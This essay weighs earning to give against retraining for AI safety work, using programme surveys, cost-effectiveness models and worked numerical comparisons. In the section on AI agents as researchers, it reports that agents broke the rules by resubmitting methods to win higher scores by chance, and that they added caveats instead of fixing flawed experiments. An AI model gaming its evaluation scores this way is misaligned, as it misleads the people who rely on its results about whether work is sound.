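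An applicant can estimate some of these numbers by asking. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* recommends asking the hiring manager what difference she would make, and suggests that the question might help her application. The manager has a reason to flatter a candidate he wants, so she would learn more by asking whether he would appoint the runner-up, readvertise or leave the post empty if she turned the job down.

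### What MATS alumni say the programme changed

Training programmes also take some people who would probably have done alignment research anyway. Before the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely have done without the programme. About 24 per cent said alignment research on their own, 13 per cent said alignment research with a mentor, and 21 per cent said work on something else at a technology company. So for up to 37 per cent of them, the programme affected how well or how fast they did alignment research more than whether they did it.

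MATS reports that in the 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because "possibly" can mean even a small chance. Fourteen per cent said that the programme brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10 per cent by more than six months. Only 8 per cent said that it made the publication much better.

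The summary doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to all 72 respondents or only to the roughly 49 who had published, so the 10 per cent could be seven people or five. Bringing a paper forward by six months makes it 12 per cent more valuable if the median time to the deadline is three years, and 41 per cent more valuable if the median is one year. So for most alumni, the time saved is a modest benefit unless timelines are very short.

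A few alumni reported much larger effects. One wrote that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, would not exist without MATS. A founder of the research group Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Others credited MATS with the founding of Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. If these accounts are right, a few organisations may be worth more than all the papers that appeared a few months early.

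Some alumni described drawbacks to MATS. One machine-learning engineer said he would probably have improved more by staying in his job, and another respondent said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. A third said MATS had led him into technical research, but he was less than 70 per cent confident that this was good.

People who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit, and fewer than half of the alumni replied. The survey also asked what MATS changed for each fellow, not for the field. If MATS had rejected a fellow who went on to publish, it would have given the place to somebody else, who might also have published. The formula for a job applies here too, with the next person on the waiting list as the runner-up.

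### Counting research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit based in San Francisco, published models of how much useful research various programmes produce for the money. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year: 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of his productivity, on adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). The model estimates a person's research in each year of a career of up to 60 years by multiplying:

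time spent on research × role × ability × relevance of the topic × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI

It adds up the years, once with the programme and once without it. The difference is the programme's benefit.

CAIS explains the method with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so the expected figure per student is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. Without the programme, they would choose topics with no relevance to safety. The programme therefore adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million, before adjusting for productivity, delay or people leaving the field.

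These are the main results from 2023, after all adjustments. The last two rows are comparisons in which a donor simply pays an unusually able researcher.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
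| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| One year of a scientist's work | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of a doctoral student's work | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist produces 84 research years in one calendar year because CAIS assumes that he is ten times as able as the average researcher and moves to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100 research years, which adjustments for productivity and delay reduce to 84. The social event's result looks very high because the event costs about $15 per person and the model assumes that it very slightly shifts the later research of many professors, each counted as ten scientists. CAIS also found that switching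 between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's result a thousandfold, so the ranking mainly reflects what CAIS staff believed about research topics.

Many inputs were guesses even in 2023. CAIS says most were second-hand estimates made after "a short moment of thought". The inputs also assume long careers, which suits a student if AI progress is slow, but not an engineer who expects a deadline in three years. The models give no value to work by lobbyists or politicians, and none of the programmes resembles a fellowship for people changing careers.

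The discount rate is still useful. CAIS values research a year from now 20 per cent less than research today, because a new topic has few researchers at first and each has more influence on its direction. By coincidence, a three-year median implies a similar risk, about 21 per cent a year. A person who accepts both reasons would discount by about 36 per cent a year, and would value one year of research today as much as 38 years of research done eight years from now, compared with six years using the CAIS rate alone.

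An engineer can also use the method to see which of her own numbers matter most. CAIS counts a research engineer as a tenth of a scientist, so becoming a scientist would multiply her estimated impact by ten. Few of the delays in this comparison would change her estimate nearly as much. The one-tenth weight was a rough guess, and it is the input that AI agents are most likely to have changed since 2023.

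### Roles that are hard to fill

Grantmakers, founders, research managers and experienced policy staff are probably the hardest people for the field to replace. Most newcomers cannot become grantmakers quickly, because funders want people with years of relevant experience, but some can take the other roles.

The case for founders is that they create jobs and supervision for other people. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that people who worry about AI tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, while founders need to be the opposite. If so, someone who has already built a company has a temperament that is scarce in the field, and she can learn about AI safety in a few weeks. She can start by sending a one-page pitch to people in the field and applying to incubators such as Catalyze Impact or Halcyon Futures, which help people start organisations.

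An ordinary trainee is less likely to succeed as a founder. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS round judged that 16 per cent of the fellows they assessed could found a research organisation within a year, and that 41 per cent could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company. A badly run organisation can also use up grants and good staff. The critic who complained about MATS fellows is pessimistic about several of the new organisations the post's author admires and offered to bet on how they would turn out.

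Research managers help fellows plan projects and solve practical problems, so mentors can concentrate on research. At MATS, the median fellow and the median mentor each reported getting 10 per cent more done because of research managers. The median fellow valued this help at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a good manager can relieve the shortage of mentors without being a senior researcher. Someone who has managed projects in a laboratory or a software company could move into this work quickly.

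People who understand institutions are valuable in policy work. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in government, as do relationships across party lines and the patience to accept a partial win. A former congressional aide can learn the main arguments about AI in a month, but a programmer can't gain the aide's experience in that time. Good chiefs of staff are also scarce. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes the job as requiring organisation-building skills, which many experienced managers outside AI safety already have.

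### When the runner-up is an AI agent

For junior research posts, the alternative to hiring a newcomer may soon be an AI agent. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes teams of five agents working on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery of users. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to choose its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten faults and did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

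Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so they also benefited from luck. A researcher who could run even ten experiments might have done much better.

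Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computer used to train the models, while a researcher cost $150. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. That is bad news for a newcomer who hopes to contribute by suggesting variations on known methods.

The agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 each for AI use. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computers and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

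The agents had ideas similar to the authors' own early ones, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiment. They also stopped with more than half of their money unspent. Another model made similar mistakes on one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The scores were low enough, though, that bias probably doesn't explain them. But before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, so a newcomer shouldn't assume that poor judgement will remain a weakness of agents throughout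 her career.

Both studies are consistent with what employers told MATS. The employers expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and said senior engineers already get more from AI tools because they notice bad code that juniors accept. An engineer who starts fifteen months of retraining now would finish in early 2028, within that period.

A more hopeful argument is that agents let one person do far more. Suppose a project takes 200 hours of engineering and 50 hours of choosing the question and checking the results. A person who works 2,000 hours a year can finish eight projects alone, or forty if agents do the engineering. If one in ten of a newcomer's projects is sound, her output rises from 0.8 sound projects a year to 4.

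However, the same tools help a senior researcher more. If half of her projects are sound, her output rises from 4 sound projects to 20. Somebody also has to check the newcomer's 40 projects to find the 4 sound ones. If the senior researcher spends five hours on each, she loses 200 hours, enough for two sound projects of her own, and the newcomer's net contribution falls to 2. So agents can make a newcomer more productive and still make employers less willing to hire her.

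Her value then depends largely on whether she can recognise bad research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could contain important errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident that a system is safe. She would be very useful if she were careful enough to find such errors, but would add to the false confidence if she approved whatever the agents produced.

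Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. This favours newcomers who learn to build evaluations over those who learn to run standard experiments, because agents can't search for better methods until someone has found a way to measure the fault. It also favours people who can watch for cheating, since the agents broke the rules in 2.4 per cent of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

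Neither study tested operations or policy work, and employers expect people skills to become more important. The opportunity for one more worker to contribute to research may be brief. Chen and colleagues already propose a tool that would automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a test.

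## Comparing the two routes for different people

An engineer can estimate what her donations would pay for and what she would add in a job, but the two estimates are in different units. To compare them in dollars, she can ask how large a donation would make up for an employer losing her. Suppose a research group would turn down $150,000 in exchange for losing her for a year but would accept $200,000. Her work there is then worth between $150,000 and $200,000 a year in donations. That range is her value beyond her pay, because the group would also save her salary if she left.

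The price depends on the employer's finances as well as her ability. A group might turn down $1 million just because it already has more money than it can use.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours asked leaders of 17 effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for a typical recent hire not having been available to anyone for three years. Its *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) reports the answers to a similar question about a recent hire who had to stop working for three years.

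| Hire, for three years | 2017 median | 2018 median | 2018, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The charity described the answers from the two years as very similar, although the senior median had tripled. Fewer than thirty people answered, and their answers varied widely, so a change in a few of the respondents could have caused the increase. Most of the organisations did not work mainly on AI.

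In 2018, eighteen leaders also estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a particular job. The median was $2.5 million both for a technical AI safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for a senior security official working on AI in the US government. But they may have had quite different ideas about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

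Answers to another question in the 2017 survey suggest that people are less scarce than prices in the millions imply. On average, leaders thought that twice as much funding would let their organisation do 36 per cent more good, and that twice as many good applicants would let it do 48 per cent more.

Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly hired so few people and rejected applicants who seemed qualified. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* (October 2018), 80,000 Hours answered that the leaders had put a value on people they had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new hire takes up senior staff's time at each of these steps and may still not work out.

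*Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which 80,000 Hours published in May 2019, adds an example about management. Suppose each employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value then adds a net $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. A 36 per cent difference in output becomes a fivefold difference in net value, so an employer can value one worker highly and another very little.

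80,000 Hours also thought it quite likely that the estimates were wrong, since most leaders seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. Some leaders could raise money easily and so put a low value on donations. The charity advised people not to rely on the figures when choosing a career. In another survey in 2019, the limits that leaders of similar organisations named most often, besides money and talent, were the time to manage new people and the time to train them.

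One critic argued that if hiring is so expensive, people should give instead, because a donation doesn't need a manager. 80,000 Hours replied that a donation does need one if the organisation spends it on new staff. A donor can avoid the costs of hiring by paying for computing power or for the salary of an employee who would otherwise be dismissed.

### A newer estimate

In its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 25 people, mostly from groups that build the effective altruism movement, how much they would accept to hire their second choice and how much to leave the post empty. The earlier surveys had combined the two.

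| Average compensation for losing the first choice | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| The second choice takes the post | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Nobody takes the post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

These amounts are lower than the 2018 averages, partly because the older question had the person stop all work for three years and didn't account for replacements. They are still rough, because respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, some found these questions too difficult, and answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 or more. A few high answers also pull the averages well above the typical answer.

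The ratio between the rows is more useful than the amounts. The first row is about a third of the second, so these leaders thought the runner-up would provide about two-thirds of the value of a hire. Rethink Priorities did not specify how long the person would stay. If she stays for three years, the first choice adds about $30,000 a year over the runner-up in a junior post and $150,000 a year in a senior one. Someone who can give $60,000 a year would then do more good by giving than by taking the junior post, but less than by taking the senior one.

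Exchange rates between money and workers don't stay the same for long. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) concluded that investment returns and the creation of FTX had shifted the balance back towards plentiful money. FTX collapsed the next year. If the money from Anthropic reaches AI safety on a large scale, each dollar will do less, and employers will want more dollars to give up the same worker. The 2024 figures are too old to reflect this, and they were not specific to AI safety organisations.

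### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An engineer can keep her job and give $60,000 a year, or leave it and spend a year retraining. After retraining, she has a 30 per cent chance of getting a post in which her work is worth $300,000 a year more than her salary. Someone else in the post would have produced half of that value, so she adds $150,000 a year. The median time to the deadline is three years, and it takes six months for a donation to fund work.

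Each score in the table is a yearly value, discounted for the chance that the deadline comes before the work begins. The multiplier is 0.89 for a lag of 6 months, 0.79 for 12 months and 0.71 for 18 months.

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the job and give | $60,000 × 0.89 | $53,000 |
| Retrain, and give nothing if it fails | 0.3 × $150,000 × 0.79 | $36,000 |
| Retrain, and return to giving if it fails | $36,000 + 0.7 × $60,000 × 0.71 | $65,000 |

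Retraining scores higher than giving only because she can go back to giving. That option adds nearly $30,000 to retraining's score, almost as much as the chance of getting a post does.

The average wait for the deadline is 4.3 years, so her lead of $12,000 a year comes to about $52,000 in total. Suppose she lives on $50,000 of savings while she retrains. If she would otherwise have donated that money now, it would have paid for about $45,000 worth of work before the deadline, so her lead shrinks to $7,000. That is far too small to rely on when every input is a guess. If she would otherwise have spent the savings on a house, the $50,000 is still a real cost, but she bears it rather than AI safety.

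She can also work out how likely she must be to get the post for retraining to be the better choice. She needs at least a 14 per cent chance without the savings, or 28 per cent with them. The example assumes almost exactly the higher figure.

The result is just as sensitive to the quality of the post. If two-thirds of the post's value is replaceable, as the 2024 survey suggests, she adds $100,000 a year instead of $150,000, and the plans tie even before she counts her savings. If the post is junior and she adds $30,000 a year, retraining comes to only $37,000. Giving is therefore the better plan for an engineer who expects to start in a junior post, unless she thinks it will soon lead to a better one.

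### If dollars do less or the deadline moves

Suppose new funders halve the value of a donated dollar, while the post remains worth $300,000 a year in today's dollars. The table repeats the comparison for three deadlines, leaving out her savings.

| Median deadline | Value of a donated dollar | Give | Retrain, no return to giving | Retrain, return to giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Full | $42,000 | $23,000 | $37,000 |
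| 1 year | Half | $21,000 | $23,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 years | Full | $53,000 | $36,000 | $65,000 |
| 3 years | Half | $27,000 | $36,000 | $51,000 |
| 10 years | Full | $58,000 | $42,000 | $80,000 |
| 10 years | Half | $29,000 | $42,000 | $61,000 |

When a dollar keeps its full value, retraining without a way back does worse than giving at all three deadlines. When the dollar's value halves, this plan does better than giving at all three, though only just with a one-year median. With a three-year median, halving the dollar's value also raises the lead of the plan with a way back from $52,000 to $103,000 over the whole horizon, so her $50,000 of savings no longer comes close to cancelling it.

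If only the deadline changes, and a dollar is counted at full value, giving beats retraining with a way back only when the median deadline is less than about sixteen months away. A longer median doesn't guarantee retraining much of a lead. With a median of three years, retraining's lead falls from $52,000 to about $4,000 if leverage also halves every three years.

Halving the value of a donated dollar while leaving the value of a research post unchanged may make retraining look better than it is. If extra money has funded the best projects, the next researcher will also work on a weaker one, so the post may be worth less too. But if grantmakers can't spend the money because there are too few good people to fund, the post may become more valuable. An engineer should therefore find out why money has become less useful before she treats it as a reason to resign.

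### A recent graduate on a modest salary

A graduate who can give $4,000 a year has little to lose by retraining. Suppose a year of study gives her a 10 per cent chance of a post in which she adds $50,000 a year, and she returns to giving if she doesn't get one. With a three-year median timeline, retraining scores $6,500 and giving scores $3,600.

However, the lead is only about $13,000 over the horizon, and someone has to pay for her year. If a funder gives her $25,000 that would otherwise have supported other safety work, the grant is worthwhile only if her chance of success is at least 16 per cent. If her chance is lower, she would do better to study in the evenings.

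She could also choose a paid job that teaches her something useful. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a job should prepare her for several careers, so that the experience is still useful if she is rejected from one of them. Research at a think tank, for example, can lead to government or to a research organisation.

Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that most people should plan over at least five to ten years, because there will probably still be useful things to do after the first three. He said that a year of training that makes someone 20 per cent more productive makes up for the lost time in four or five years. This is slightly too generous, since with exactly five years left, a year of training leaves four years at 1.2 times the value, equal to 4.8 ordinary years. Breaking even takes six years in total. If the deadline is uncertain, a 20 per cent gain is enough when the median is longer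 than about 3.8 years. Todd added that many people can improve by more than that.

### A senior policy official

For a senior official, donations hardly affect the comparison. Suppose she can give $15,000 a year, which scores $13,000. She could instead leave government, with a 50 per cent chance of finding a post within six months where she adds $200,000 a year. That scores $89,000, even if she gives nothing when she fails to find such a post.

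But she could also work on AI in her current job. She could start immediately and keep giving, without risking unemployment. If the AI work she can do there is worth more than about $76,000 a year, she should stay. Part of the advantage Todd sees in ten years of government experience comes from holding the office, and she would lose that part if she resigned.

She should therefore ask for a transfer or an AI brief before she applies elsewhere. An outside group may value her enough to wait a few months while she finds out whether either is possible. Leaving makes more sense if her department has no role in AI policy, or if its rules prevent her from saying publicly what she knows.

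### An AI company employee with shares

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic can give $200,000 a year in shares, but the lock-up and grantmaking delay the work it funds by a year. With a three-year median, her giving scores $159,000, three times the first engineer's. If she pledged in time for the company's match, the total could be several times higher.

The shares she already owns are no reason to stay, because she can give them away after she resigns. She should count only what she would lose by leaving, such as future pay, unvested shares, any donation match that depends on her employment, and her influence inside the company.

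The main objection to staying is that her work brings the deadline closer. Funders expected to give roughly $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, or about $200,000 for every hour of the year. If a year of her work brings the deadline forward by one hour, the field loses about as much preparation as her gift funds.

Nobody knows whether an hour is the right order of magnitude. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and a year of their work brings the deadline three months closer. Each employee's equal share is 26 minutes, which costs the field $89,000, less than the score of her gift. But a researcher who speeds up progress ten times as much as the average employee would cost the field $890,000.

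She might first reply that someone else would do the job if she didn't. If the runner-up is 90 per cent as good, her taking the job adds only a tenth of the harm, or $8,900 for an average employee. But the same argument reduces the good she does, because about half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares and the runner-up might have been a donor too. The argument also fails for people with rare skills, who are likely to speed up progress most.

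She might also reply that her company is more careful than its competitors. If it takes the lead from a reckless company, her work could reduce the risk even though it makes AI arrive sooner. But if competitors respond by moving faster, everyone has less time to prepare. An outsider can't easily tell which of these is happening, and an employee who owns shares has a strong financial incentive to believe the first.

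Influence is a better argument for some jobs than for others. A manager who can delay a release, or a researcher who tests models before release, may do more good through her job than through her donations. An engineer who builds billing software has little say over releases or testing. Unvested shares also weaken an employee's influence, because her managers know how much money she would lose by resigning in protest. In the same conversation with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd discusses the need for people at AI companies to keep questioning their own motives, and how much their colleagues affect them.

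Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think it is wrong to help create a serious danger even if one's donations more than make up for it, just as a factory owner can't excuse poisoning a river by giving to a hospital. The fraud at FTX made many donors more sympathetic to that view. The view also fits 80,000 Hours' condition that the job be morally neutral or better.

The case for staying is therefore strongest for someone who is easy to replace, doesn't make the models more capable and gives away most of what she earns. It is weakest for a gifted researcher who does make them more capable. A safety researcher at the same company doesn't have to choose between the routes in the same way, since she already does direct work and can also donate. But some groups that evaluate or criticise AI companies may refuse her money.

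### Savings, burnout and the way back

In a year without pay, the engineer loses pension contributions and the savings that would have protected her if she fell ill, as well as the money she would have donated. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that one-year grants suit people with few commitments, but not someone with a family and a mortgage. Even start-ups usually raise enough money for 18 to 24 months, partly to attract people who would refuse a shorter job.

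Earning to give can also strain a donor's relationships and finances. In *AMA*, a discussion with someone who had earned to give for ten years, a reader mentions that a partner may disapprove of giving away 10 per cent or more, or find it stressful. In 2017, 80,000 Hours suggested that some donors could give earlier by drawing on savings or extending a mortgage, but recommended this only for people who would remain financially secure. A short timeline makes giving this way more tempting, but donors who borrow must still repay the loan if the forecast is wrong.

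The worked comparison assumes that the engineer can return to a job as well paid as the one she left. If she could give only $30,000 a year afterwards, retraining would score $51,000, slightly less than giving. Retraining scores higher only if she can give at least $36,000 a year after she returns. There is a serious risk that she will earn too little to do so if AI agents take over much of a software engineer's work while she is away. She should ask her employer for unpaid leave before she resigns, since a promise that she can come back may help her plan more than a grant would.

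Repeated rejection can also wear people down. A commenter on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* imagines Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that good people are scarce. She gives up a promising career, keeps applying for jobs and ends up worse off. Her distress matters in itself, and it would also reduce what she could give. If burnout kept the engineer from working for six months, she would donate $30,000 less.

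The commenter advises applying without quitting the day job. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* likewise recommends low-commitment tests and a solid back-up plan. People can also be too pessimistic about themselves. 80,000 Hours sometimes met people who got a job they had almost not applied for because they thought they had no hope.

The value of such a test is easy to estimate. Suppose half of the engineers like her have a 50 per cent chance of getting a post and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, so the average is still 30 per cent. She doesn't know which group she is in. Before resigning, she could spend three months of evenings on a small project, show it to researchers and apply for a few positions, while continuing to give. She would resign only if the results were good.

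If the test always identified her group correctly, this plan would be worth about $27,000 more than resigning at once, after allowing for the delay and the $50,000 of savings an unsuccessful retraining year would use up. If the test were wrong for one person in four in each group, the plan would still be worth about $12,000 more. The test would help even if its only effect were that weaker candidates kept their jobs.

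### Giving while studying

The engineer could also avoid resigning until she has an offer. Suppose she keeps giving $60,000 a year and studies for ten hours a week, and that it takes her two years instead of one to reach a post. If her chance of success is still 30 per cent, the plan scores:

| Part of the plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Two years of giving | $20,000 |
| The chance of a post after that | $28,000 |
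| Continued giving if she doesn't get one | $24,000 |
| Total | $72,000 |

This is better than the $65,000 for full-time retraining, and she keeps her savings. The extra year of delay matters less than the donations she continues to make. Even if evening study cuts her chance of a post to 20 per cent, the plan is worth about as much as full-time retraining.

The plan can fail in ways that full-time study avoids. After a day of programming, she may learn too little in the evening, or give up after a few months. Someone with small children may not have ten free hours a week. Many fellowships require full-time work, so she would have to take three months off to do one and give about $15,000 less. Full-time study is probably better for someone who has already passed a test of her ability, has a grant and can get her job back.

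With a one-year median, the mixed plan scores $50,000, compared with $42,000 for giving alone and $37,000 for full-time retraining. Most of the $50,000 comes from her donations, because she has only a one-in-four chance of finishing her retraining before the deadline. She might then choose a shorter course and look for an operations or engineering job she could start within months.

Studying can also improve her donations. Someone who has replicated a paper and talked to a dozen researchers can better judge a request for $20,000, and is more likely to hear about it before a foundation does. She can still use that knowledge when she donates, even if she never finds a job in AI safety.

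Couples can split the two routes, with one partner keeping a well-paid job and covering the other's living costs during retraining. The household will give less during that time, but it will still have one income if the retraining fails. A single person can do something similar by saving for six months before she leaves her job, though she will have less to give while she saves.
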